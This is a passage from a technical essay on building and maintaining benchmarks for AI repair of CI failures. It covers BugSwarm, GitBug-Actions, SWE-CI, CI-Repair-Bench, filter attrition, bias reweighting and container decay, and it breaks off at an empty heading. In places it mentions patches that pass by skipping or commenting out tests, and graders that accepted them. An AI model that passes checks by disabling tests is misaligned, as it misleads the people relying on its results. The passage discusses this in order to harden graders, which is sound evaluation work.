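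They also make it harder to tell whether a partial fix has caused a new failure or uncovered an old one. The builder can find many of the old failures in advance with a diagnostic run of the failing version. For this run only, each command gets its own step, later steps run even after a failure, and GitHub doesn't cancel the rest of the matrix. This would show all the errors Ruff reports in Diffusers at once. If the installation fails, though, the tests can't run, so the builder has to repair the installation before checking for later failures.

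How unfair this is to the AI system depends on whether it can run the checks. In the original evaluation of CI-Repair-Bench, the system received the log and submitted one patch without seeing another run, so it had to guess at anything the log didn't show. In the later *RETRACE* experiments, the agent could run quick checks as it worked. Muna and colleagues gave it one problem at a time in the same copy of the project, so its earlier edits remained. A builder can't remove hidden failures without changing the task, but can record which instances have them so that users can look at those results separately.

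### The dispute over BugSwarm

An instance can pass every check so far and still be useless for a particular kind of research. In *Critical Review of BugSwarm for Fault Localization and Program Repair* (2019), Durieux and Abreu judged 112 of BugSwarm's 3,091 pairs (3.6%) suitable for evaluating tools that repair programs automatically and tools that locate the code responsible for a failure.

Their starting point was that these tools need a bug in the source code that at least one test exposes, and that the same bug should not appear twice. They turned this into eight requirements:

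| Requirement | Pairs that failed it |
|---|---|
| The pair reproduced in all five attempts | 142 of 3,091 |
| The Docker image is available | 8 of 2,949 |
| No other pair has the same failing commit | 1,182 surplus pairs of 2,949 |
| The diff is not empty | 2 of 1,767 |
| No other pair has the same diff | 198 of 1,767 |
| A test failed | 705 of 1,767 |
| Only Java or Python files changed | 1,301 of 1,767 |
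| No test changed | No separate count |

Many pairs failed more than one requirement, and 163 met them all. Durieux and Abreu read the patches of those 163 and classed 112 as bug fixes and 40 as something else. They could not decide about the other 11. (A summary box in the review gives 146 and 99 instead of 163 and 112, apparently left over from an earlier count.)

The 3.6% makes BugSwarm look worse than it is, because the total of 3,091 counts many commits several times. If each failing commit counts once, the share is 112 of 1,767, or 6.3%. The requirement that removes the most commits rejects a pair if the developers touched any file other than Java or Python code, even if that file has nothing to do with the repair. Tuesday's Farebox commit would fail this requirement because of the paragraph in the user manual, and the Diffusers commit would fail because of its README. Extracting the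 reference fixes first would probably have let more pairs pass.

Tomassi and Rubio-González replied in October 2019. Besides explaining that BugSwarm includes flaky pairs on purpose, they made these points:

- The repeated commits are deliberate, because BugSwarm collects pairs of jobs. Some researchers want every configuration, and anyone who doesn't can filter them out on the website.
- The duplicate diffs are real. Travis CI can build a pull request twice, once on its own and once merged with the main branch, and both builds give the same diff if the main branch hasn't changed. They promised to detect such cases in future versions.
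- The review overestimates the disk space, at 3,680 GB. Docker stores the parts that images share only once, which brings the total down to 2,246 GB.
- The collection is "not meant for a single target application". Restricting it to problems that existing tools can handle would not help the field.

Whether the last point is a good defence depends on the intended use. A benchmark of CI repair needs the failures that Durieux and Abreu excluded, such as the 183 commits that didn't compile and the 154 that broke a style rule. It also needs repairs to configuration files, and to tests, like the one in Sanic. But a style violation is useless for a tool that uses a failing test to search for faulty lines of Java, and running the tool on the whole collection would understate its performance.

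Other defects matter for almost any use. An instance with a missing image can't be run, and duplicate diffs give one repair extra weight in the score. Durieux and Abreu also found a pair whose "fix" was to ignore or comment out tests. Such a pair meets all three conditions of the acceptance test if the oracle checks only that the job passes, so somebody has to read the patch or compare the number of tests before and after it.

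The best part of the review may be its recommendation that benchmark creators publish a fixed selection for each research field. With BugSwarm's filters, research groups can choose different subsets and report percentages that nobody can compare.

Durieux and Abreu required fixes to change only source code, because they knew of no repair tool that could handle other files, but they expected such requirements to change. Tools built on language models can now edit any text file. *CI Bench* (2026) compares three such tools on 100 failures from BugSwarm, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying models. The best tool, SWE-Agent, produced correct patches for up to 36% of the failures.

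### Checking in a fresh container

A builder who works inside a container can change it in ways the set-up script doesn't record. Suppose the Farebox tests need a missing library, and the builder installs it from the command line but forgets to add the command to the script. The tests will pass in that container and fail for everybody else.

Bouzenia and Pradel measured how often this happens to AI agents. In BenchMeUp, an agent builds each instance in stages, such as setting up the project, building both versions and writing the test scripts. After each stage, BenchMeUp copies the agent's files into a fresh container, runs them, compares the results with the plan and repeats the checks from earlier stages. If anything fails, the agent gets the results and can try again.

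The agents completed 198 instances across program repair and three other tasks. In 108 of them (55%), at least one stage that had worked in the agent's container failed in a fresh one. Of the 170 such failures, 82 occurred because the build relied on something left over in the old container, and 47 because the test scripts didn't work in the new environment. The agents corrected all of these failures before BenchMeUp accepted the instances.

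The 55% figure may not hold for other builders. The agents used an inexpensive model, deepseek-v4-flash, and a stronger model or a careful person might leave fewer such faults. But the check adds very little to the work of building an instance, and without it more than half of these would have had a fault that their builder couldn't see. For comparison, Bouzenia and Pradel ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same model and task descriptions but without BenchMeUp's procedure. Only 10 of its 200 instances met all their criteria, compared with 180 of BenchMeUp's 198. The fresh containers can't explain the whole difference, because BenchMeUp also gives its agents a common plan and stricter rules for choosing candidates.

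Running the scripts in a fresh container shows that they work elsewhere, but not that they check the right thing. Bouzenia and Pradel inspected 40 instances by hand and found six in which the command for evaluating patches didn't handle special cases. One of these commands accepted a patch because no test had failed, but the patch had marked the test as skipped.

CI-Repair-Bench gets a clean environment automatically from GitHub's hosted runners. Builders who use local containers have to delete the old container and start a new one from the saved image.

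### What to run and what to keep

Each of these runs should start in a fresh environment, with enough repetitions to exclude flaky results:

| Run | Expected result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Failing version | The error in the original log | Environment drift, or a failure by chance |
| Failing version, continuing after errors | No failures beyond those in the log | Hidden failures |
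| Failing version with an empty patch, through the grader | The grader rejects it | A broken grader |
| Developers' passing version | Every required check passes | A faulty environment |
| Failing version with the reference fix | Every required check passes, and as many tests run as in the developers' passing version | A missing change, or disabled tests |
| The same, with one change taken out, for each change in the fix | The workflow fails | An unnecessary change |

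The builder should keep these records with the instance:

- both commit IDs and a copy of both versions
- the original workflow and any simplified version, with the reason for each removal
- the exact ID of the container image, or the runner version for hosted runs
- the original log, and the log and test results of every run in the table
- the reference fix, as a patch that applies to the failing version, and the developers' complete diff
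- the failures that the original log shows and, separately, the hidden ones
- any other instances with the same failing commit or the same diff
- the type of failure and the types of file in the fix, so that users can select what suits their tools

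## How much the filters discard, and which failures go missing

Most candidates never reach these final checks. The loss of candidates at each filter, which builders call attrition, raises the cost of each finished instance. It also changes what the benchmark measures if some kinds of failure drop out more often than others.

### BugSwarm: one mined pair in 80

Tomassi and colleagues started from 2.5 million failed jobs. Only 18% of these formed a pair with a passing job under the next-build rule, and the numbers then fell as follows:

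| Step | Pairs left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Failed job with a matching pass in the next build | 447,790 | |
| The code is still available | 261,633 | 58.4% |
| The original jobs ran in Docker | 183,094 | 70.0% |
| The Docker image is still public | 101,265 | 55.3% |
| Tomassi and colleagues had time to try the pair | 55,586 | 54.9% |
| The pair reproduced at least once in five attempts | 3,091 | 5.6% |

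The second-to-last row reflects a time limit rather than a filter, so dividing 3,091 by 447,790 (0.7%) understates the yield. If the 45,679 untried pairs reproduce at the same rate as the others, the total would be about 5,600, or one in 80 mined pairs.

The first three filters remove 77% of the pairs and need little more than a search through logs and commit histories, so most of the 60,000 hours of computing time presumably went into replays. The total comes to about 65 minutes for each pair tried, but 17 pairs failed for every one that reproduced, so each reproduced pair took 19 hours. The figure rises to 33 hours each if we count pairs of builds instead of pairs of jobs, and to 536 hours each if we count only the 112 pairs that Durieux and Abreu thought suitable for testing repair tools.

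Python supplied 68% of the mined pairs but only 41% of the reproduced ones. Most of this shift happened during the replays, which worked for 9.5% of the Java pairs and 3.5% of the Python pairs. Among the reproduced pairs, 35% of the Java ones had originally ended in an error, typically a dependency problem, compared with 4% of the Python ones. Python's dependency failures may be harder to reproduce, or they may have been rarer in the mined pairs. The published counts don't show which, because they list the kind of failure only for the pairs that reproduced.

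### GitBug-Actions: 17 good fixes from a month of commits

Saavedra and colleagues began with Go repositories that had at least 50 stars and took up less than 200 MB.

| Step | Left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that meet the search criteria | 21,891 | |
| They have a single test workflow | 3,465 | 15.8% |
| A local replay produces test results | 1,626 | 46.9% |
| Commits in these repositories from January 2023 | 9,567 | |
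| The test results fit a bug-fix pattern | 33 | 0.3% |
| The fix is stable and runs offline | 21 | 63.6% |
| Saavedra and Silva judged it good on inspection | 17 | 81.0% |

Few commits fix a bug, so most of the fall from 9,567 to 33 is not a loss. The losses are the 16 candidates that dropped out afterwards, six of them because they needed internet access, and an unknown number of bugs in the 20,265 repositories that never produced test results.

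The work took 54 hours with 32 parallel workers, or about 102 worker-hours for each good fix. Finding the repositories took 12 of those hours and is needed only once, so a second month of commits would take about 79 worker-hours per fix. Saavedra and colleagues estimate that a full year of commits would take 516 hours on the same machine. At 17 good fixes a month, a year would produce about 200.

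These figures are several times BugSwarm's 19 hours, although the hardware differs, so the hours aren't directly comparable. BugSwarm replays failures that the CI service has already found, whereas GitBug-Actions has to run thousands of working commits to find a few broken ones. The longer process yields fixes that all run offline and that someone has read.

### SWE-CI and CI-Repair-Bench

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe *SWE-CI*, a benchmark for long-term maintenance in which an AI system develops an old version of a project over many rounds until it passes a later version's tests. They drew the tasks from commit history rather than CI records, despite the benchmark's name. They searched the main branches of 4,923 Python repositories for stretches in which the dependencies stayed the same, then paired the first commit of each stretch with the last, keeping only pairs that differed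 by at least 1,000 lines.

This produced 8,311 pairs. Chen and colleagues could build a working environment for only 1,458 of them (17.5%), even though their program added missing libraries and tried again. They then dropped pairs if the later version's tests could not start on the earlier code, or if the number of passing tests differed by fewer than five. That left 137, from which they chose the 100 with the longest histories. The yield is 1.2%, much like BugSwarm's, though the two pipelines have little else in common. These counts no longer describe the benchmark that people download. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a published release with 226 tasks, more than the 137 that passed the automatic filters in the original paper.

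Muna and colleagues describe every filter used to build CI-Repair-Bench but don't say how many candidates each one removed. The dataset's description page gives no counts either, so the 567 instances could be a tenth of the candidates or a thousandth. They mention repeated identical failures as one reason for the small number. A builder can discard many such runs without losing a distinct failure, since Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that 75.8% of failing runs directly follow another failing run of the same workflow.

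The number of repositories is uncertain. The paper gives 103, but the description page gives 105. The paper's list contains both "LightRAG" and "lightrag", with three instances each. These may be one project counted twice.

### Failures that come from outside the code

Suppose a library that Farebox uses removes a function in its newest release. A scheduled run fails although nobody has changed Farebox, and a developer fixes it by requiring the previous release in `requirements.txt`, the project's list of libraries. This is routine CI maintenance, and an AI system for repairing CI should be able to do it.

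Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues give an idea of how common such cases are. In 6.8% of failing streaks, the first failure is on the same commit as the last success, but the recovery comes with a new commit. The researchers suggest that something outside the repository broke the workflow and the developers had to adapt. These streaks last longest, with a median of 8.5 hours. They also make up about 12% of the streaks that end on a new commit, which are the only ones that can supply a pair. In some of them, the new commit may have had nothing to do with the recovery.

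Each pipeline tends to lose the Farebox case, but in a different way:

- GitBug-Actions saves the container of the passing version and runs both versions in it. The failing version then has the older library too, so the failure disappears.
- SWE-CI uses only stretches with unchanged dependencies, so a task can't include the repair. Projects that update their libraries every week probably drop out altogether, because few of their stretches would contain 1,000 changed lines.
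- CI-Repair-Bench excludes instances whose outcome has become unstable through dependency drift. If the library later restores the function, the failing version passes and the instance goes. If not, the failure is stable, but the benchmark still excludes it unless the developers also changed a Python file.

Under the Python-file rule, a repair to a project's list of libraries would qualify if the list is in `setup.py`, which is itself a Python file, but not if it is in `requirements.txt` or the newer `pyproject.toml`.

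Nobody has measured how many pairs this rule removes, but a finding by Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues gives a rough lower limit. They found that 6.4% of the new commits that end a failing streak change either nothing or only workflow files, so these commits could never qualify. The true share must be higher, because the researchers count dependency lists and other configuration as project files.

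Muna and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving out failures caused by dependencies, environments and "tooling drift", but their own filters remove many of the same failures. For example, they count unavailable outside services as environment errors, yet one filter excludes instances with unavailable services. This exclusion is practical, because GitHub can't test a patch against a past server outage. Still, the benchmark covers all three kinds of failure much less well than its stated aim suggests.

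### What remains in CI-Repair-Bench

The 893 failure labels that Muna and colleagues gave the 567 instances break down as follows:

| Failure type | Labels | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linting (rules for code quality and style) | 208 | 23.3% |
| Dependencies | 148 | 16.6% |
| Tests, including assertion errors | 143 | 16.0% |
| Formatting | 121 | 13.5% |
| Runtime errors | 85 | 9.5% |
| Syntax errors | 68 | 7.6% |
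| Package installation | 48 | 5.4% |
| Configuration | 34 | 3.8% |
| Environment | 32 | 3.6% |
| Documentation and type checking | 6 | 0.7% |

Linting and formatting together account for 37% of the labels, and environment failures for less than 4%. Dependency failures seem to have survived the filters quite well, but their 148 labels are weak evidence that repairs to dependency lists are still in the benchmark. The category includes any run in which Python can't find a module. The missing `cgi` module in Farebox would probably get this label, although the repair is one deleted line of Python.

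The labels are not very reliable. The tenth record in the dataset appears to come from a run of mypy, a type checker, but it is labelled "Syntax Error" and "Code Linting". The share of instances with a formatting failure also rose from at most 21% in the original paper to 52% in the later count by Muna and colleagues, which covered almost the same instances.

There is no good Python baseline for comparing the table with CI failures in general. *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) summarises a manual study of 375 failed runs, in which problems with tests, compilation and configuration were the most common of 16 types. According to Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues, tests caused 32% of those failures, whereas at most 25% of instances in CI-Repair-Bench have a test failure. However, the 375 runs came from Java projects, and Java code has to compile before its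 tests can run, so some of the difference is unrelated to filters.

### A few projects supply most of the instances

Two projects, agno and axolotl, supply 84 and 51 of CI-Repair-Bench's 567 instances, almost a quarter of the total. Ten projects supply 55%. A common measure of concentration divides the square of the total by the sum of the squares of each project's count. It is about 21 here, so the benchmark is as concentrated as one with 21 projects of equal size. BugSwarm is similar, with 47% of its pairs from ten projects and 12% from a single Java library, byte-buddy.

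When one project dominates, the same few developers, workflow and style rules appear dozens of times, so an AI system that happens to cope well with agno's set-up gains a lot. Muna and colleagues describe 40 projects individually and list environment failures for only two, agno and conan, so many of the 32 may come from these two. The lists seem to be abbreviated, though, since none includes a configuration error.

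The filters are only partly responsible, because CI failures are unevenly distributed even before filtering. Among workflows with a single purpose, Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found that the 1% with the most failing streaks produced 44% of all the streaks. A benchmark that represents the average failure should therefore contain many instances from a few projects, but most people who read a score probably have the average project in mind, which calls for a more even spread. Limiting each project to ten instances would reduce CI-Repair-Bench to 351 instances, with no project supplying more than 3%.

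### Measuring the bias

A benchmark builder can find out which failures the filters remove, even if the excluded runs can't be rerun, because the original logs record what went wrong.

1. Save the log of every mined pair before GitHub deletes it, and record which filter removed the pair.
2. Draw a random sample from the pairs that each filter removed, and another from the finished benchmark.
3. Label the type of failure in all the samples from the logs alone, without knowing which sample a log came from.
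4. Compare the share of each type before and after each filter.

With 400 logs in a sample, each share is accurate to within about five percentage points at 95% confidence. The labelling has to use the logs alone because the excluded pairs have no tested reference fix. Muna and colleagues also used the reference fixes to label their instances, so their labels would not be comparable.

A language model can do most of the labelling. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues used one to sort more than 150,000 workflows by purpose, such as building or testing, after trying it on 100 that they had labelled by hand. The model found 96% of the purposes they had assigned, and 82% of its labels matched theirs. When they rechecked the 32 workflows with disagreements, they found that the model had been right about 18. Before the three human raters discussed their labels, their agreement was only 0.53, on a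 scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Failure types may be just as hard to agree on, so it is worth having two people label part of each sample.

Tomassi and colleagues nearly made this comparison when they read the logs of 100 pairs that had not reproduced. If they had also noted how each original job failed, they would have had a first estimate of BugSwarm's bias.

The method misses whatever the logs don't show. An installation error can hide a failed test, and some pairs drop out because their log is missing. The method also can't detect bias that arises before the first filter. For example, a miner that looks for two different commits never collects the streaks that end on the same commit. To include them, the builder also needs a random sample of all failing streaks, with each streak counted once so that long ones don't dominate.

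### What reweighting can repair

A builder who knows the original mix of failures can reweight the benchmark score to match it. The reweighted score is the sum of P × s over all failure types, where P is a type's share of all mined pairs and s is the AI system's repair rate on the benchmark's instances of that type.

Take an invented benchmark with 200 instances from 1,000 mined pairs:

| Failure type | Mined pairs | Instances kept | Instances repaired |
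|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 400 | 100 | 20 |
| Formatting and linting | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Dependencies | 250 | 18 | 2 |
| Outside services | 150 | 2 | 0 |

The plain score is 54 out of 200, or 27%. The reweighted score is 0.40 × 20% + 0.20 × 40% + 0.25 × 11% + 0.15 × 0%, or about 19%. The plain score is higher because the filters kept 40% of the formatting and linting failures but only 7% of the dependency failures.

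If the AI system had repaired one of the two service failures, the plain score would have risen by half a point and the reweighted score by 7.5 points, because each of these two instances stands for 75 mined pairs. The reweighted score is only about as precise as a plain score from 59 instances, by the usual approximation (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). If the filters had removed all the service failures, reweighting could not have corrected for their absence, because there would have been no repair rate to weight.

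More seriously, reweighting assumes that the surviving instances of each type are typical of the ones that were lost. This is reasonable when the loss has little to do with the repair, such as when a developer deleted the branch, but it is a poor assumption for failures involving outside services. The two survivors of that type may have remained because their failure was permanent and had a simple fix in the code, while the other 148 were intermittent.

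Instances with several labels complicate the calculation further because they belong to more than one row. The builder can give each combination of types a separate row, but many of these rows would contain only one or two instances. Publishing the repair rate and number of instances for each type, along with the original mix, is usually better because it lets readers see how much a reweighted score depends on a few tasks.

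### Strict filters or a second set

Strict filters are the right choice for instances that count towards a score, because chance results add noise to every comparison. Unstable instances may still be worth keeping, because they contain the failures that CI repair otherwise misses. BugSwarm excludes pairs that didn't reproduce, but Tomassi and colleagues thought these pairs could be useful to researchers working on build repair.

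A builder can publish the unstable instances as a second set with its own name and score. This set could test diagnosis instead of repair by giving the AI system the log and asking it to decide whether to change the repository, rerun the job or wait for a service to recover. The history provides at least part of the answer, since a failure that disappeared on the same commit needed no patch. A benchmark that contains only repairs never counts rerunning the job as correct, although it is often the right response in practice.

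Some of these instances could move to the main set later. If a test fails because it depends on a public web service, someone may be able to add recorded replies from the service to the container, but only if the builder has saved the code, the log and the reason for the exclusion. Storage is unlikely to be a problem, since at Long Code Arena's average of 145,000 characters per log, the logs of 100,000 excluded runs would take up about 15 GB before compression.

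An excluded pair adds nothing to the second set if it is a duplicate or if its code and log are both gone. Jobs that need a project's passwords are of some use for diagnosis, but nobody outside the project can run them.

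## Keeping instances runnable after release

An instance that passes every filter can still stop working a year later because a download server closes, a package index drops an old encryption method, or GitHub retires the operating system that a workflow specifies.

### How five Java collections aged

To measure how often this happens, Zhu and Rubio-González re-ran the bugs in five Java collections in July 2022, using each collection's own definition of "reproducible" (*On the Reproducibility of Software Defect Datasets*).

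| Collection | Bugs tested | Still reproducible | Age when tested | How the creators preserved the libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 864 | 96.9% | Grown over more than 8 years | On their own server |
| BugSwarm | 1,795 | 69.0% | 32 months | Docker images, but most libraries downloaded at each run |
| Bears | 251 | 54.6% | 46 months | Not at all |
| GrowingBugs | 570 | 29.8% | 15 months | On Defects4J's server, which lacks many of them |
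| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 26.6% | 57 months | Not at all |

GrowingBugs was the youngest of the five but had already lost 70% of its bugs, so age doesn't explain the order. It extends Defects4J and uses the same software, but its creators did not add the new bugs' libraries to the server. All 112 bugs from the JacksonDatabind project in Defects4J still worked, but only 12 of the 39 in GrowingBugs did. The server may not fully explain the difference, because people built Defects4J by hand.

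BugSwarm has the strictest definition of a working pair, requiring the whole job to end as it did originally. In 148 pairs, the tests still gave the original results, but a later step of the job failed. Counting these pairs as working raises the share of BugSwarm pairs that work to 77%. A benchmark would keep them if it ran only the tests, but not if it required every job to pass.

### Thirteen months of repairs

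Zhu and Rubio-González followed 1,795 BugSwarm pairs for 13 months, re-running them every 12 days on average and repairing what broke. In that time, 1,124 pairs (62.6%) broke at least once, and 275 broke more than once.

The breakages came in waves. The median round had 14 newly broken pairs, but the worst had 379, because one change to a popular server can affect dozens of projects at once. Most repairs were correspondingly simple:

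| What had changed | Repairs made | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, a Java build tool, could no longer download libraries with TLS 1.0, an old encryption standard | 730 | Switch to TLS 1.2 |
| Unofficial sources of Ubuntu packages had closed | 679 | Remove them, since the builds did not need them |
| The packages for Ubuntu 12.04 had moved | 392 | Use the new address |
| Maven's central repository had stopped accepting unencrypted requests | 339 | Change "http" to "https" |
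| A server with certain Java versions had closed | 316 | Use the official source |
| Five smaller causes, mostly dead links | 492 | New links, or a fixed version number |

Zhu and Rubio-González wrote ten patches by hand, and a program applied them 2,948 times to 1,055 broken pairs. The other 69 stayed broken. Their tests failed unexpectedly, for reasons such as an expired key or security certificate.

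None of the ten patches changes the bug or its fix, so the tasks stay the same. But maintenance has to continue, because 31% of the pairs failed in July 2022 even though BugSwarm already included all ten patches.

To prevent further breakage, the researchers saved each pair's libraries inside its Docker image. This worked for all 1,700 pairs they tried and made the images only 5% larger on average. Over the next eight months, between 82% and 87% of these pairs reproduced in each round. Most of the rest needed something that Maven and similar tools do not manage, such as a package for another programming language.

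The researchers also disconnected the images from the internet. At first only 920 of the 1,700 pairs still worked, but after general repairs 1,257 did. More than 95% of those 1,257 kept working in every round over the eight months. The few failures they inspected were timeouts, all in two projects.

The offline group did better partly because the test had already removed the difficult cases. After eight months, about 1,217 offline pairs still worked, compared with about 1,450 of the full 1,700 with internet access. A builder who releases only instances that run offline leaves out a quarter of the collection, including some that would have kept working. It may be better to release both groups and label the instances that need the internet.

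### Storing the finished image

Saavedra and colleagues keep a bug in GitBug-Actions only if it runs offline in its saved container. Six of their 33 candidates failed this test.

Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus (2024) used the same tool on a larger scale to build *GitBug-Java*. They searched the 2023 history of 1,363 Java projects and found 348 candidate bugs, but could save an environment for only 341. Some of the other seven needed a library that had disappeared between the search and the export, although the whole project took only a few months. Another 100 candidates failed offline or had flaky tests, and 13 more failed because of Docker faults. Manual inspection reduced the rest to 199 bugs.

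The average environment takes up 412 MiB, so the whole collection needs roughly 86 GB. Silva and colleagues keep it on Zenodo, a research archive hosted by CERN. An ordinary image registry would be riskier. For *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) looked for 3,620 images that GitHub projects had uploaded in 2023 and found that 2,079 (57%) were gone, though most projects, unlike a benchmark, have little reason to keep old images.

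A stored image still depends on the speed and type of the processor and on the clock, so Saavedra and colleagues are optimistic in describing their bugs as "designed to be executable for eternity". In *SWE-rebench*, a talk about running a monthly coding benchmark, Badertdinov (2026) mentions several images that received a default date in the 1970s, which broke tests that depended on the time. Tests can also break when the clock passes the expiry date of a certificate inside the image. A builder can look for such problems by running each image with the clock set a few years ahead. If a test fails, the evaluation script can set the clock to the date of the original commit.

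### Rebuilding from a recipe

A Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, takes up a few kilobytes, and anyone can read or change it. These advantages make it appealing to publish only the Dockerfile and let users build the image themselves.

Malka and colleagues repeated 5,298 image builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. They ran each one less than two years later, in a fresh virtual machine with the original commit and settings. Only 3,836 (72%) still produced an image.

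For 1,096 of these, they could also list the packages in the original image and compare them with the new one:

| What the old and new images had in common | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same packages, whatever their versions | 573 | 52% |
| The same packages, with the same major versions (3.x) | 406 | 37% |
| The same packages, with the same minor versions (3.12.x) | 271 | 25% |
| The same packages, with exactly the same versions | 70 | 6% |

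A single changed package among hundreds counts against an image in these comparisons, but the changes were rarely that small. In half the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed. Malka and colleagues did not run any tests in the rebuilt images, so their figures don't show how often a bug would disappear or a fix would stop working. The next section describes cases in which a rebuilt image changed the verdict on a patch.

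Writing a Dockerfile carefully helps only a little. Malka and colleagues checked whether each Dockerfile followed the usual advice, such as specifying exact package versions, and found that all the rules together explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a build succeeded. One likely reason is that a Dockerfile can fix the versions of the libraries it names but still install new versions of their dependencies. Docker's official images, which experts write, did better, with 106 of 121 (88%) still building. Even at that rate, a benchmark would lose about one instance in eight within two years.

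The build recipe is worth keeping with the stored image, because anyone who has to repair the environment needs to know how it was built.

### Freezing the package index by date

A useful compromise for Python is to install packages from the package index as it was on the day of the original commit. The workflow in Long Code Arena's Diffusers record does this by starting a small helper service beside the job and pointing Python's package installer to it. The service's address includes the date of the failing commit, January 10, 2024. Other workflows in *lca ci builds repair*, such as Sanic's, do the same with their own dates. Muna and colleagues use the same service in their copy of the Diffusers record. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* describes a similar service that the builders use when they create their images. It offers only the versions released by the time of the original commit.

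This method suits CI repair because it can preserve failures caused by a new library release. A dated index, unlike a container saved from the passing version, still supplies the new release, which lacks a function Farebox needs, so the failing version crashes as before. The developers' fix also still works, because the index includes the previous release.

However, the method covers only Python packages. The Diffusers workflow also specifies `ubuntu-latest`, which GitHub keeps updating. The helper service is an image in one user's GitHub account, so every workflow that relies on it would fail if that image disappeared.

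### When an updated instance becomes a different task

Because CI-Repair-Bench runs on GitHub's own machines, it changes whenever they do. Muna and colleagues therefore have a maintenance rule:

1. Re-run all instances periodically. (They don't say how often.)
2. If a workflow uses something that no longer exists, such as an old runner or package version, change it to the nearest configuration that works, and keep the same checks.
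3. If the change causes new failures, add the smallest repair for them to the reference fix.
4. Update the stored workflow and logs, and preserve the original type of failure and the purpose of the repair.

The second step is usually harmless. Suppose GitHub withdraws the ready-made action that installs Python for Farebox, and the builder switches to its successor. If Monday's version still returns a wrong fare and the one-character fix still passes, the task is the same.

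The third step is more doubtful. Suppose the only working version of the formatting tool requires a different layout in twelve files. Under the rule, the reference fix grows from one character to several hundred lines. An AI system then has to correct the age limit and reformat the project, so a patch that passed in March fails in September. The type of failure and the purpose of the original repair may be unchanged, but the task is harder, and the two scores are not comparable.

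It would be better to reformat the files in the failing version before giving it to the AI system. The starting code then differs from the historical commit, which the builder should record, but the task is still to correct the age limit.

After an update, a builder can check whether the task has changed by confirming that the failing version still produces the original errors, the old reference fix still passes without additions, and patches that AI systems submitted earlier still receive the same verdicts. If any of these results has changed, the instance needs a new ID.

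The published counts for Long Code Arena's CI repair set show no loss of instances over time, even though its workflows also run on GitHub. The original paper from June 2024 describes 77 instances, and the page for *lca ci builds repair* showed 78 in October 2024. The ID numbers run from 4 to at least 196, so the builders evidently discarded many candidates, possibly before the first release. The dataset's description has no list of changes that would explain the extra instance, but it does say that instances may be removed on request.

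### Replacing old tasks

Another way to deal with ageing tasks is to stop using them. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* describes a benchmark that began with 1,319 tasks from issues filed since January 2024, with plans to add new ones every month. According to Badertdinov, his team evaluates about 30 models on SWE-rebench each month, using only tasks from the month before.

Fresh tasks reduce the risk that a model has seen the fix in training, and their libraries are usually still available. But each month's score comes from a different set of tasks, so a model that rises from 40% to 45% may only have been given easier tasks. To compare models fairly, the team has to rerun them all on the new tasks, and it runs each task five times.

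New tasks also bring new faults, some of which become visible only when an AI agent attempts the task. Badertdinov's team therefore prepares 10% more tasks than it needs. Operational problems still invalidate one or two model runs each month.

CI histories may not supply enough failures in a single month for a precise benchmark score. GitBug-Java found an average of 20 usable bugs per month in the part of 2023 it covered, and a score from 20 tasks is accurate only to within about 20 percentage points.

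*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection, intended mainly for training models. It includes more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages with prebuilt images, so tests don't need to install anything from the network. The tasks are also labeled for known problems, such as dependence on outside services. Another 120,000 tasks come with installation instructions instead of images. If these fail at the same rate as the Dockerfiles in Malka and colleagues' study, more than a quarter will no longer build in two years.

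### Repairing a fixed set

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the tasks and repairing them continually. They worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. These tasks do not come from CI records, but they run in Docker containers and age in similar ways to tasks that do. People reviewed them before release with help from AI models, but users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months.

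In the repair process, one AI agent collects evidence about a task, such as user reports and records of earlier attempts. A second agent looks for defects and drafts a repair, and a third questions the diagnosis and runs the reference solution. The agents can only propose changes, and a human maintainer decides whether to accept them. This caution seems justified, because only 57% of the tasks the process flagged were repaired in the final release.

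The new release, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has repairs to 28 tasks. In 16 of them, the instructions and the tests disagreed. Twelve had suffered from drift, and eight had too little memory, time or another resource. (Some tasks had more than one defect.)

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 combinations of models and agent software on both versions. Individual scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, and some combinations moved as many as three places in the ranking. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The repairs raised the average score by about four points, assuming results on the other 61 tasks did not change.

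Five tasks whose instructions and tests didn't match account for 63% of the change, so most of it had little to do with ageing. In one of them, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% once the tests accepted correct solutions they had previously rejected.

Drift was the only defect in eight of the repaired tasks, and their average pass rate fell from 45% to 40% after the repair. In most of the eight, drift had broken the reference solution, but agents could still solve the task another way, so there was little reason for the repair to raise the pass rate. In `overfull-hbox`, a fault in the environment had left the tests without the correct answer to compare against, so they accepted some wrong solutions. Its pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair. Many of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

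Drift was also the defect that the cheaper AI models judged least consistently, so Buchanan and colleagues rely on re-running the reference solution to find it. They write that every drift defect breaks that solution. This may be true of Terminal-Bench, but it would not be true of a CI benchmark. If the library that broke Farebox restores the missing function, the reference fix still passes, but so does the version without the fix. A maintainer therefore has to re-run both.

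For CI repair, maintaining a fixed set of instances seems better, because good instances take a lot of work to build and many maintenance changes apply to dozens of them at once. The builder can still add recent failures in each release and report results on them separately, to show whether models do worse on fixes they can't have seen.

### A maintenance routine

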